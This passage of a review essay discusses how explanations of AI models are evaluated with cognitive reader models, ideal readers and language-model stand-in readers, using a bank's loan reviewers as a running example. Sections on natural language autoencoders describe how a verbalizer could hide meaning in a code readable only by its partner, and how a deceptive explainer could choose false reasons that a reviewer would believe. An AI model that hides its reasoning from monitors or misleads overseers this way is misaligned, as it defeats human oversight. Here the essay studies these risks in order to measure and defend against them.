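The paper reports a correlation of 0.99 between people's accuracy and CoAX's. A correlation ignores errors that all go the same way, though, and on the income data CoAX was too low in every condition, by 3 to 8 points. (Chi, Davies and colleagues (2026), in *COGENT*, had a similar problem with simulated computer users, whose mental states were related to one another much as people's are but had the wrong strength.)

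The top row is weak evidence of whether people understood the model, because anyone can work out the label by adding up the attribution bars on screen. The conditions that showed bars only in training are a better test. The paper describes a lasting benefit in these conditions as significant, but in its tables for the three datasets, only one of the six comparisons with the no-explanation group is significant.

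Matching a group's average is also easier than predicting one person's answers. Judging by the likelihood scores for people shown attribution bars, CoAX typically assigned a probability of 73% to the answer the person chose. A small neural network assigned 65%, and chance would be 50%.

CoAX has more settings to adjust than the network, so the paper also reports the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes each one:

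BIC = number of settings × ln(number of answers) − 2 × log-likelihood

Lower scores are better, and with 18 answers each setting adds 2.9 points. For attribution bars, the neural network scored 21.3, a program that copies the most similar training cases scored 22.3, and CoAX scored 25.7, yet the paper's table marks CoAX as the best.

CoAX's figures seem to contain an error. Bin Rawshan and colleagues say they chose the strategy with the lowest BIC for each block, and one available strategy was random guessing, which has no settings and scores 25.0. CoAX's average should therefore be 25.0 or less, but it is between 25.7 and 26.0 for all three kinds of display. A penalty for five settings would produce the 25.7, but the paper lists three for adding up bars. With three, CoAX would score about 19.8 and beat the neural network.

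Predicting answers that the researchers had not used for fitting would be a clearer test, but the paper doesn't report one. The researchers fitted CoAX's strategy and settings separately to each block of 18 answers, then scored it on the same 18 answers. They also tuned the simpler programs on participants' answers, so the comparison isn't completely one-sided, but it doesn't show how well any of the programs would predict new answers.

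The same doubt applies to the strategies CoAX detected. When importance bars were on screen, 22% to 35% of sessions best fitted the strategy that ignores them. If those fits are right, the readers in those sessions didn't use the bars at all, which no score computed from the explanation alone could reveal. But 18 two-option answers are weak evidence of how somebody reasoned, and nobody asked these participants how they reasoned. The paper doesn't report whether the fitting procedure can recover the right strategy from simulated readers whose strategy is known.

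### Predictions about untested designs

A reader model is most useful if it can predict how well people will do with designs nobody has tried. Bin Rawshan and colleagues ran virtual experiments with 100 simulated readers per condition. They varied the number of training cases from 1 to 13, the number of features from 1 to 9, and the method that produced the bars.

CoAX predicted that more training cases would help readers who saw no explanation, up to a point, but would make no difference to readers who saw attribution bars. It predicted that extra features would lower accuracy without an explanation and raise it with attribution bars. It also predicted that, of the four attribution methods, the one based on plain gradients would help readers least.

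The prediction about extra features is doubtful. The formula for adding up bars doesn't account for nine bars being harder to add than five, so CoAX may predict an improvement only because it leaves out that effort. In the apartment-price experiments of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people did worse with an eight-feature formula than with a two-feature one. Those participants had to multiply as well as add, so the result may not apply to bars, but that would be easy to test.

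The researchers call these results hypotheses and warn that "real user studies must still be conducted for conclusive claims". They also warn against taking the strategies from developers, who may not think like users. Finally, they caution against treating CoAX's accuracy as a target, since it covers only the task of predicting the model's output.

### Choosing a strategy

CoAX gives each reader one strategy per block of cases, whereas in the second model, CoXAM, the reader chooses the strategy. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, interviewed 24 students about two ways to explain a model as a whole. One is a set of weights, which the reader multiplies by the feature values before adding up the results. The other is a small decision tree, which the reader follows from one threshold to the next.

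The students had to predict the model's output and to change one feature by just enough to flip it, which is what the rejected loan applicant wants to know how to do. To predict the output, they calculated roughly with the weights, relied on a general sense of which features pushed which way, or traced a path through the tree. To flip it, they worked backwards from the weights or their general sense of them, moved a feature across one of the tree's thresholds, or repeated a change they had made before.

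CoXAM picks the strategy with the highest expected value:

value = chance of success − γ × seconds needed

The setting γ is how much the reader minds spending time. For a prediction based on adding up contributions, the chance of success depends on how one-sided they are:

evidence = size of the total ÷ sum of the sizes of all contributions

CoXAM models a decision as a gradual build-up of noisy evidence, a standard approach in psychology, so evenly balanced cases take longer and produce more mistakes. It also adds one second for each number read and two for each mental calculation.

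The bank's list shows why a reader might skip some of the numbers. It has seven contributions, counting the 12-point head start. Their sizes add up to 55 and, with their signs, they total −19, so the evidence is 19 ÷ 55 = 0.35. A reader who looks only at the head start, the debt and the missed payment gets 12 ÷ 36 = 0.33. With plausible settings, those figures give chances of success of 85% and 84%. If we count only reading time and subtract 0.02 for each second, reading seven numbers scores 0.85 − 0.14 = 0.71 and reading three scores 0.84 − 0.06 = 0.78. Skipping the small bars is therefore better, and students in the CoAX interviews often did this.

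A neural network inside CoXAM makes the choice. It learned by trial and error on four other datasets, which stand in for a person's past experience. CoXAM also has a memory in which recent and often-used facts are easier to retrieve. Remembering a decision tree requires recalling the right feature, threshold and branch at every step, so one lapse can make the whole path wrong.

### How well CoXAM fits people's answers

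The main study had 340 participants and excluded 300 others who failed a comprehension check. Each participant worked with either wines or mushrooms, described by six features, and predicted a model's output 40 times, then tried to flip it 40 times.

Neither format was best in every case. For mushrooms, people who could see the explanation predicted correctly 79% of the time with the tree and 66% with the weights. For wine, people who had to work from memory were right 72% of the time with the weights and 64% with the tree. People were also better at flipping the output on wine with the weights (44%) than with the tree (27%). The better format depends on the data, the task and whether the explanation stays in view, which a single score for each format would not show.

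CoXAM reproduced much of this pattern. Across 12 combinations of dataset, format and presence of the explanation, its average accuracy correlated with people's at 0.91 for predicting outputs, where it was typically off by 1.8 percentage points, and at 0.72 for flipping them, where it was typically off by 5.5. With only 12 averages, though, a correlation of 0.72 is compatible with a true value from about 0.25 to 0.92. The simulated readers also had settings fitted to the same participants, and the paper reports no held-out test.

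For single answers, CoXAM typically assigned a probability of 58% to 62% to what the person predicted. Its BIC scores, where lower is better, ranged from 48.8 to 54.1. A coin toss would score 55.5 over 40 answers, so CoXAM always did better than that, but sometimes narrowly. The researchers also compared CoXAM with simpler programs, but only one of those programs' 14 scores was clearly better than a coin toss. That score, 47.1 for a decision tree on the mushroom data, was also better than CoXAM's 52.5.

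For the flipping task, the paper compares CoXAM with a simple formula in which people choose features in proportion to their overall importance to the model. The listed BIC scores favour CoXAM in all six conditions, but they include no penalty for its three fitted settings. Adding the full penalty would make the simple formula better in four of the six. However, one of the three settings mainly controls how far people move the feature, which the simple formula doesn't predict. If only the other two settings are penalised, CoXAM scores better in all six conditions, though by less than two points in four of them.

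CoXAM's account of why people choose a strategy is even less well supported. When given both formats, CoXAM chose the tree even on the wine data, where using a general sense of the weights was slightly more accurate, because following the tree took 9.1 seconds instead of 11.1. Those times come largely from assumptions about how long reading and calculating take, and the researchers didn't compare them with participants' actual times. They present CoXAM as a way to anticipate user study results and avoid testing designs likely to fail, but say that later studies with people remain essential.

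### Comparing a heat map with one's own

The other models describe readers of tables. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, deal with heat maps over photographs, using a theory with one adjustable setting. They suggest that people start by assuming an AI sees what they see. When a heat map appears, they compare it with the region they would have highlighted themselves for each possible label, and move towards the label that matches better:

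new belief in a label ∝ old belief × e^(−λ × (1 − similarity))

Similarity is 1 when the heat map and the person's own map have the same pattern and 0 when they don't overlap. The parameter λ controls how strongly a mismatch counts against a label.

In one of the paper's examples, people had to guess whether the AI had called an image a toaster or a quill. Suppose a reader starts out 80% sure of "toaster". The heat map has a similarity of 0.3 to the region the reader would highlight for a toaster and 0.8 to the region they would highlight for a quill. If λ is 5, the reader's belief in "quill" rises from 20% to 75%.

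The exponential curve comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who proposed it as a universal law of how far people extend what they know about one thing to similar things. *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (2023) supports the law with 605,019 judgements of natural images, although heat maps are a different kind of image.

Yang and colleagues tested the theory on 89 images, 59 of which the AI had misclassified. One group of 41 people guessed the AI's label without a heat map, which gave the starting beliefs. Others drew around the important region for each label. Another 46 people guessed with the heat maps. The maps raised accuracy by 14 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 3 when it was right. The theory predicted a rise of 12 points and a fall of 2, without using information about which images the AI had misclassified.

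The predictions and the actual results had a rank correlation of 0.86 over the images. That figure overstates the theory's success, because some of the agreement comes from the starting beliefs, which the researchers had measured. In a better test, they fitted λ on 88 images and predicted the answers for the one left out. The full theory had a smaller error than a version that ignored the heat map, one that compared maps pixel by pixel, and one with a different curve. The starting beliefs and drawings also came from other people, so this is stronger evidence than either Singapore study offers, even though the model is much simpler.

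The theory needs dozens of drawings for every image and label, so it can't yet score a large set of explanations automatically. The researchers also discarded 95 of the 160 people who drew regions for the true labels, mostly because their drawings were too different from everyone else's. This makes the typical drawing cleaner, but the theory leaves out readers with unusual expectations. The experiment covered only one heat-map method and two labels per image.

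If the theory is right, a heat map makes readers more likely to choose whichever label it seems to justify, whether or not the map is faithful to the model. In the experiment, the heat maps made people less accurate on 33 of the 89 images.

### What an ideal reader could do

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, take the opposite approach and ask how well anyone could do. They start from a decision with a right answer and a payoff. Suppose 70% of loan applicants repay, and a reviewer earns a point for approving each applicant who will repay and for rejecting each one who won't. A reviewer who sees no files does best by approving everybody, which is right 70% of the time. If an ideal reader who used each file perfectly would be right 85% of the time, then helping reviewers use the files better can add at most 15 percentage points to what approving everybody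 achieves.

Reviewers already use some of that information. If the best use of their unaided decisions would give 80% accuracy, only 5 points remain to be gained from new information. If explanations raise accuracy by 2 points in an experiment, that looks like a failure compared with 15 points but a fair result compared with 5.

Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal reader who has the file and the model's output, because the explanation method computes it from those two. This ideal reader already knows how files and outputs relate to the right answer. A reviewer who doesn't know how the bank's model works can learn from an explanation without being irrational, so Guo and colleagues go too far when they conclude that anyone who offers an explanation is assuming an irrational reader.

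To compare explanation methods, Guo and colleagues therefore calculate what an ideal reader could achieve with the explanation alone, or with the explanation and people's unaided decisions. They applied this to two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Their unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of the available value, and heat maps improved their accuracy by 10 points. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations contained almost nothing that people's decisions didn't already reflect, and their effects on accuracy ranged from −2 to +1 points. The original researchers could have predicted this result and chosen another task if they had run the analysis first.

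But in the first experiment, random highlighting improved accuracy by 7 points even though it told readers nothing about the reviews. An ideal reader would gain nothing from random highlights, so the benefit must come from how real people behave. Perhaps the highlights made them read more carefully. A realistic reader model could test that idea, while an ideal one can only rule out information as the source of the benefit.

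A third example concerns how many descriptions to show. Guo and colleagues trained two small language models, one of them on toxic comments, and asked a reader to tell which was which from descriptions of the patterns active inside the model. An ideal reader needed three descriptions and gained nothing from a fourth or fifth. The actual reader, a larger language model standing in for a person, gained nothing from one or two descriptions, 2 points from three, 3 points from four and 4 points from five. A designer who relied on the ideal reader would have shown only three descriptions, although the actual reader did better with five.

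Ideal readers are most useful for finding out why people did badly. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates two kinds of loss, one from following an AI too often or too rarely and the other from failing to tell good recommendations from bad ones. If the bank's reviewers accept the right share of recommendations but the wrong ones, telling them to trust the model more or less won't help. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) used an ideal reader to find information that people were neglecting, and changed SHAP to highlight it. The new version reduced people's errors more than ordinary SHAP did.

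A realistic model of the reader doesn't show the highest accuracy an explanation allows. If CoAX predicts 65% accuracy with importance bars, a designer can't tell whether that is close to the best possible with that display or whether readers are missing most of the information in it. A model of an ideal reader shows which is true, but it would rate a clear chart and a badly designed one as equal if they held the same numbers. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) lists as a limitation that its method measures only what an ideal decision-maker could gain.

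Even the ceiling is an estimate. Every photograph or text is unique, so an ideal reader with enough detail could memorize the right answer for each one. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar cases, which discards some information. People who see the original photographs might notice some of what was discarded, and could in principle beat the estimated ceiling.

### Building a cognitive reader model

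To build a model like CoAX for the bank, researchers should first interview the bank's own reviewers as they work through files, because undergraduates and crowdworkers may reason differently. They should continue until new interviews reveal no new strategies. They should also keep participants who misread the display. Excluding these people makes the data cleaner, but if a third or a half of the bank's reviewers would also misread it, the model will describe the wrong readers.

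The next job is to turn each strategy into steps that give a probability for every possible answer, including strategies for guessing and for ignoring the explanation. The mistakes need equations too. The loan reviewer who misread the bank's list was following this rule:

predicted score = old score − points listed for the features that changed

The experiment should include files on which this rule and the model disagree, because reviewers who use different strategies will give different answers on those files. Before recruiting anyone, the researchers can simulate reviewers with known strategies and check that the fitting procedure identifies those strategies.

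They can then fit the model to some of each reviewer's answers and score it on the rest. They should compare it with a coin toss, a reader who always gives the most common answer, and a few simple machine learning models. The report should give the average error and the probability that the model assigned to people's actual answers, as well as any correlation.

The last tests use new people and then a new kind of explanation. For the second, the researchers fix every setting and publish the model's predictions before running the experiment. CoAX's claim that people do better with nine attribution bars than with five would be a good one to test first.

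## Using language models as stand-in readers

CoAX and CoXAM each took interviews and hundreds of participants to build. An easier approach is to test simulatability with a language model in place of a person. The evaluator gives the language model the explanation, asks it to predict what the explained model will do, and scores the explanation by how much the predictions improve.

### From student models to language models

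*Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) treats explanation as a kind of teaching. One student model learns to imitate a teacher model from a set of the teacher's decisions, and another learns from the same decisions with explanations attached. Both then predict the teacher's decisions on new cases, without explanations, and the difference in their accuracy is the explanations' score. A student model can train on thousands of examples, whereas the people in Hase and Bansal's experiment studied 16 or 32.

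Pruthi and colleagues tested the idea on film reviews in which people had highlighted the passages that supported their verdict. After training on 600 reviews without highlights, the student matched people's verdicts 75.5% of the time. With highlights, it reached 81.5% if training pushed its attention towards the highlighted words, but only 75.2% if it learned to predict the highlights as a separate task. So the benefit of the same highlights depended on how the student used them.

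They then compared seven explanation methods for text classifiers. Attention and Integrated Gradients helped students most, while plain gradients and LIME helped least, and the ranking was mostly the same across students. They also noticed that an explanation listing all of the teacher's weights would let a student copy the teacher perfectly. They closed this loophole mainly by allowing only formats that people can understand, so even this automatic score depends on a judgement about human readers.

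Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, trained a separate program for each task and each kind of explanation. The tasks included predicting a model's output, judging whether raising a feature would raise the output, and spotting a fault in the training data. When the program's accuracy differed greatly between two explanations, people's accuracy differed in a similar way. Chen and colleagues recommend using these programs to screen explanations before a user study. They deliberately left out human biases, so their program is closer to an ideal reader than to the loan reviewer.

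*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) tested language models that explain their own answers. Its test, called counterfactual simulatability, is much like Hase and Bansal's counterfactual test. A reader sees the model's explanation and predicts its answer to a related question. If a model explains a rejection by saying that any missed payment rules an applicant out, the reader should expect it to reject the next applicant with a missed payment too. A language model can act as the reader without special training.

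### Explanations that give the answer away

An explanation such as "This applicant does not qualify" lets a reader predict the rejection without learning anything about the bank's model, a problem called label leakage.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, correct for it by having the stand-in predict each case three times, from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. A case counts as leaking if the stand-in gets it right from the explanation alone. Within each group of cases,

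gain = share right with both − share right with the input alone

adjusted score = (gain on leaking cases + gain on other cases) ÷ 2

Two made-up methods explain a model's verdicts on 100 loan files. One states only the verdict, and garbles it in ten files. The other describes how the model treated the applicant's debts and payments. With the file alone, the stand-in reader is right 60% of the time in every group.

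| | Leaking files | Gain on leaking files | Gain on other files | Overall gain | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 90 | 40 | 0 | 36 | 20 |
| Reasons | 40 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The bare verdict has the larger overall gain, but the reasons have the higher adjusted score because that score weights the two groups equally, regardless of how many files each contains.

The correction is only partial, because the bare verdict still scores 20 points, all from the leak. If it had leaked in all 100 files, there would be no group without a leak, and the formula could not give a score. Withholding explanations during the test, as Pruthi and colleagues do, handles this case better, because the student was already given the verdicts on the files it studied, and an explanation that repeats them adds nothing. But that test gives credit only for explanations that help the student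 on new files, and a rejected applicant may just want to understand one decision.

Penalizing every leak would also be a mistake, because good reasons for a rejection usually make the rejection easy to guess. Hase and colleagues estimate that about 85% of human-written explanations leak on one set of commonsense questions and 97% on a set of sentence comparisons.

Lists of features can also leak the class. Pruthi and colleagues warned, as did Jacovi and Goldberg, that the position of the highlights can encode it. But *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) lets its stand-in see explanations during the test, on the grounds that highlighted input features contain no additional information.

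Hiding the class names creates a different leak. Researchers sometimes replace names such as "surgeon" with "Class 0" so that a stand-in cannot solve the task from its own knowledge. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) built a dummy explanation that only attached the word "surgeon" to Class 0. It scored higher than every real method they tested. They recommend including such a dummy in any comparison of this kind, since a method that cannot beat it may only be revealing the names.

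### Descriptions of neurons and internal states

In research on the inside of language models, the usual reader of explanations has for some time been a language model. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI gave a language model text that strongly activated a neuron in GPT-2 and had it write a short description of what the neuron responded to. A language model then used the description to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to each word of other text. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real responses. Other researchers have since used a similar method to label the patterns found by sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal state into a small number of recurring parts.

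Suppose a neuron responds to the word "late", and its description is "late payments". In a bank's files, "late" always refers to payments, so the description predicts every response and scores 1. In 100 words of other text where "late" appears ten times, five of them about trains, the description misses those five and its score falls to 0.69. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) notes that Bills and colleagues themselves warned that the score can't be used to distinguish what a neuron responds to from something that merely occurs alongside it.

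A newer method describes a model's whole internal state at one point in a text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model they want to explain. One copy, the verbalizer, turns the state (a long list of numbers) into a few short passages of English. The other, the reconstructor, tries to recover the numbers from the English. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

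score = 1 − (reconstruction error ÷ error from always guessing the average state)

Early training on summaries written by Claude, Anthropic's language model, gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The reader in this score is the reconstructor, which is trained alongside the verbalizer, so the verbalizer could learn to write text that only the reconstructor can decode. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the score doesn't require the text to be readable or true. They keep the text readable by starting from the summaries and penalizing the verbalizer for drifting from their style.

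### What reconstruction cannot establish

Šekrst and Geld divide a description into a part that identifies a state and a part that says what the state does. In their example, a description says that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the state is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to find the right numbers from the list of words alone, so the claim about softening bad news could be false or missing without lowering the score.

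Their argument supports the conclusion that the score rises when a claim moves the reconstruction closer to the original numbers, whether or not the claim is true. They go too far when they conclude that the score is "completely insensitive" to claims about what a state does, because they concede elsewhere that such claims can affect the reconstruction.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves the related result that no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that an outside reader will learn the truth. If a verbalizer swapped the words "approve" and "reject" in every description, and the reconstructor swapped them back before doing anything else, every reconstruction score would stay the same, but a person would read the opposite of the original meaning.

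The proof shows what could happen, so Denamganaï also tested what does happen, using two open models and about 95 conversations for each. A language model read a description of the explained model's internal state during a conversation. It then had to rank a true account of the conversation above false ones that changed one or two details. Some accounts are easy to spot without any evidence, so Denamganaï measured the improvement over a reader given shuffled evidence:

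gain = (score − score with shuffled evidence) ÷ (perfect score − score with shuffled evidence)

Gain is a reader's improvement over the score it gets with shuffled evidence, divided by the largest improvement possible. For example, a reader that scores 0.55, compared with 0.40 on shuffled evidence, has a gain of 0.15 ÷ 0.60 = 25%. When the language model read the descriptions, its gain was 12% for one of the models being explained and about 25% for the other. When it read the conversation itself, its gain was 92% to 100%. Other automatic readers had gains of 58% to 74% on one of the models, but for the easier task of identifying which conversation a description came from. The descriptions got the subject right but left out or invented the details.

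A private code does not seem to be the reason. For one of the models, a reconstructor that had never trained with the verbalizer did no worse than the verbalizer's usual partner. For the other model, the usual partner did better on some tests, but both reconstructors failed to separate true accounts from false ones.

Readers may not need a description of a conversation they can read themselves, so Denamganaï also tested whether they could tell that a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, which the conversation does not show. A simple classifier trained on the internal states could detect the hint's influence, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint.

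Other recent work also finds that descriptions can aid reconstruction without being true. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes cases in which reconstruction depends on the wording of a false claim. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) retrained the system on three open models and found that invented content increased as reconstruction improved. According to Šekrst and Geld, the rate of invented content stayed flat in Anthropic's own measurements, so the increase may depend on the model or on how researchers count inventions. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether descriptions help to uncover hidden knowledge, misleading hints and fabrications. Results on all their measures improved early in training, but some got worse with extended training.

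A reconstruction score lacks an independent check. *Understanding Confabulation* uses a separate model as the reader and compares its predictions from the right description with those from a mismatched one. Using a separate reader removes the worry about a private code, but a false description can still help a reader predict. To check a claim about what a state does, researchers have to change the state and observe the model.

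Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a description of Claude's internal state as it wrote a rhyming couplet. The description suggested that Claude was planning to end the second line with "rabbit". They edited it to say "mouse", turned both versions back into numbers, and used the difference to alter Claude's internal state. This changed the rhyme about half the time, which is decent evidence that the state affects the rhyme, since the test measured Claude's own output. In another experiment, they edited a description to say that even numbers were penalized instead of rewarded, and Claude's outputs changed. They take this as a sign of what Claude believed. Šekrst and Geld object that the state might not be a belief, because something else, such as a representation of the task instructions, could respond to the same edit in the same way.

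Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest treating descriptions as hypotheses to confirm by other means. Šekrst and Geld reply that this works least well for hidden goals and deception, where there may be no independent way to find out the truth. They would at least separate the identifying part of a description from the claims about what the state does, and mark any untested claim as a hypothesis.

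### How machine readers differ from people

Even a stand-in that predicts perfectly could be a poor substitute for people, because a useful score has to improve when people's understanding improves. Hase and colleagues checked this by taking the reader's role themselves on 600 cases. They agreed with the stand-in about whether the explanation leaked in 78% of cases, but agreed less about whether it helped. In 159 cases the explanation turned the stand-in's wrong prediction into a right one, but it did the same for the human reader in only 50 of them. The rank correlation between the two sets of gains was 0.29. Scores like this can still rank explanation methods sensibly when averaged over many cases, but they are weak evidence of whether a particular explanation will help a person.

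*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* used newer models and yes-or-no questions such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Twenty-eight people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, with and without its explanations:

| Reader | Average gain in accuracy from explanations |
|---|---|
| People | 2 points |
| Stronger language model | 15 to 16 points |
| Weaker language model | 30 to 32 points |

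The machines answered a larger set of questions about three models, so the rows are not strictly comparable. The machines could also decline to predict, while people had to guess, so part of the machines' gain may come from answering more often. Even so, a researcher who had tested only the machines would have expected far more benefit than people got. On the questions people answered, the machine's predictions matched theirs about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for coin tosses.

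People's confidence also rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale, far out of proportion to the gain in accuracy. Some participants abandoned a correct guess because of a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to the follow-up question. Tests with a stand-in model would not detect this risk if the same details didn't change the model's guesses.

Language models can also predict a classifier's output too well without an explanation. Poché and colleagues asked language models to predict the output of text classifiers. Like Hase and Bansal, they made sure that the classifier was wrong in half of the test cases, so always giving the correct answer would score only 50%. Given only the task and the class names, without explanations or examples of the classifier's decisions, the stand-ins scored above 70% on several datasets. They must therefore have given the same wrong answer as the classifier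 on at least 40% of its mistakes. The stand-ins seem to have shared some of the classifier's tendencies, perhaps because the same texts are hard for both.

That left little for the explanations to add. One method described the category "dentist" with words such as "Ph.D." and "Professor", while another used "Dentistry" and "teeth". Both got the same average score on a task that involved telling dentists, physicians and surgeons apart. Explanations made the clearest difference when the categories were hard to distinguish, such as anger and annoyance. The stand-ins had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so larger models might use explanations better. They might also need explanations less, as the stronger language model did in the experiment with GPT-4's answers.

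When a stand-in reader already knows the task, it is hard to tell what it learned from an explanation. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked GPT-5-mini to predict how three smaller models would answer questions about Wikipedia passages. Its accuracy rose by 18 to 24 points when it saw a model's chain of thought on another question about the same passage. But when it used the chain of thought of one model, Llama, to predict the other models' answers, its accuracy still rose by 18 points, compared with 24 when it predicted Llama's. About three-quarters of the benefit therefore had little to do with Llama specifically. The chain of thought probably helped mostly by pointing out what was in the passage.

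Giving the stand-in another model's explanation is a useful control. If it helps as much as the right model's explanation, the score is measuring help with the task. Hase and colleagues found a related difficulty in an experiment where machines predicted models' answers better and people predicted people's answers better, by an average of about 13 points.

A language model also gets the whole explanation in its prompt, whereas a person may stop reading after the second reason. In the apartment-price experiments, people did worse with a complete eight-feature formula than with no formula. With a stand-in that can easily multiply and add, the same formula would get a nearly perfect score. Researchers could use a continuation probability to choose how much of the explanation the stand-in sees, but they would first have to measure that probability in people.

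Stand-in readers don't always agree with one another. In the study by Poché and colleagues, three stand-ins made the same prediction about 85% of the time, but a fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, reversed the usual result that explanations help slightly. Hong and Roth compared GPT-5-mini's results with those of trained student models. The two agreed well about chains of thought, but weakly or not at all about most lists of important features. When several stand-ins agree, the result is less likely to be a quirk of one model, but it can still be wrong about people, since all the stand-ins may know the task and read every word.

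### When the machine is the real reader

These differences matter because the language model is standing in for a person. If an AI system will do the overseeing instead, the model's extra knowledge and patience are part of the situation being tested.

For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked AI agents to find the root cause of a language model's misbehaviour, which other researchers had deliberately trained into it. Agents that could read descriptions of the model's internal states succeeded more often than agents with other tools, sometimes without access to the training data that caused the misbehaviour. The researchers knew how the model had been trained, so they could check the agents' answers, which makes this a better test of the descriptions than their reconstruction score.

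If the bank replaces the loan reviewer with an AI agent, it should test explanations on that agent, with the same instructions and tools the agent will have at work, and repeat the tests whenever it changes the agent. The best explanation format might be one that no person could follow. The bank would still need to check whether the agent and the loan model make the same mistakes, because an agent that shares many of the model's errors could predict its decisions very well and still approve the wrong ones. If the agent writes a report for a manager who makes the final decision, the bank also has to test that report on people.

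If the bank keeps its human reviewers, the AI agent is only a proxy for them. The bank could validate the agent by giving it and a sample of reviewers the same files and explanations, and asking both for predictions in every case. The most important test is whether the agent's gains rank the explanation methods in the same order as the reviewers' gains. Including a method known to confuse people, such as a list that invites the loan reviewer's misreading of Shapley values, would show whether the agent's score falls when human understanding does. Hong and Roth treat it as an open question how closely language models' predictions match human thinking, but *Enhancing Understanding* refers to an established positive correlation between scores based on such predictions and people's ratings of usefulness. The correlations Hase and colleagues reported are too weak to rely on without such a check.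 They also found that their adjusted score had little relation to crowdworkers' ratings, which depended most on whether the explanation gave the answer away.

### Explanations that adapt to the reader

A language model could also write the explanation itself, using what it infers about the reader. Kim and colleagues (2025) propose this in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*. The model would explain itself in a conversation, infer what the user knows, and use that to help the user understand it better, as a good teacher would. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that language models could adjust the wording and level of detail to the reader's expertise. They warn that a rewritten explanation can add or leave out causes, and want a verification step to catch this.

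The loan reviewer example shows why this could work. A model with access to the reviewer's plan to add back 12 points for lower debt could explain that the missed payment would still subtract the full 24, whereas a fixed list can't respond to a particular misunderstanding.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that evaluation becomes harder because the user's replies help determine the explanation. Two reviewers may never see the same text, so researchers have to score how the explainer teaches overall instead of scoring a single explanation. A language model playing the reviewer would have to ask a beginner's questions and make a beginner's mistakes, and instructing it to do so may not be enough. When Poché and colleagues explicitly told their stand-ins to imitate a classifier, the predictions generally got worse.

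Kim and colleagues also consider the approach less suitable for high-stakes settings where the model might be deceptive. A model that can identify what a reviewer misunderstands can also identify which false reason the reviewer would believe. Testing the reviewer on new files, with the conversation closed, would reveal some of these false beliefs, but only if the false reason leads to a wrong prediction on some of those files.

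## Choosing, combining and reporting the scores

Which of these kinds of score the bank needs depends on how it will use the result.

### Choosing by purpose

Suppose the bank tells a regulator that its loan model ignores the time of day at which people apply. This claim is about the model's mechanism, so its truth doesn't depend on who reads it. Its score shouldn't include a reader model, because better wording could then raise the score without making the claim any truer. If the claim includes an attribution, the bank also has to state what the number means, but it doesn't need data on readers to do that.

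A reader model is essential if the bank has settled on Shapley values and is choosing between a table, a bar chart and a paragraph of text. All three contain the same numbers, so any test of the numbers would give them the same score, as it would have for the two formulas in the apartment-price experiments. Testing with real readers is better, but a reader model can first narrow twenty designs to the two or three worth testing that way.

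When an overseer has to decide whether to approve the loan model for another month, the bank needs both kinds of score, one for the explanation's faithfulness and one for its usefulness to the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, and that a faithful one may still be too technical or too far from the user's task to help. The reader model should predict how many faulty decisions the overseer catches, because scoring how readily the overseer approves would reward persuasion. The final test should use the bank's own reviewers.

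The score can also be used to train a system to write better explanations. Training needs thousands of scores, which makes a reader model tempting, but this is also its riskiest use because training tends to exploit the reader model's errors. *RewardExplainer* (2026) avoids asking for a reader's opinion. It explains why a reward model, which grades a language model's answers, graded one answer higher than another. It then tests those explanations by intervention and trains the explainer on the results.

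*Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes scoring a language model's account of itself by simulatability, with either a person or software as the reader. In its example, the account is that the model refuses a prompt if and only if the prompt contains the word "bomb". That would be a poor rule, but if the account is accurate, an auditor learns from it where the model will refuse too much and too little.

### Combining faithfulness with a reader score

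Publishing faithfulness alone is cheap and suits claims about mechanism, but it can't distinguish a clear display from a confusing one. A single blended number covers both qualities and gives a leaderboard its ranking. The trouble is that one quality can make up for the lack of the other, as with these three made-up explanations of the loan model:

| Explanation | Faithfulness | Uptake | Average of the two | Uptake, if faithfulness is at least 0.7 |
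|---|---|---|---|---|
| One clear sentence, largely invented | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.625 | excluded |
| Bar chart of the top three reasons | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.600 | 0.45 |
| Full table of effects and interactions | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.575 | 0.25 |

The invented sentence ranks first on the average because it is so easy to understand, but this makes it worse, since more people come away with a false reason.

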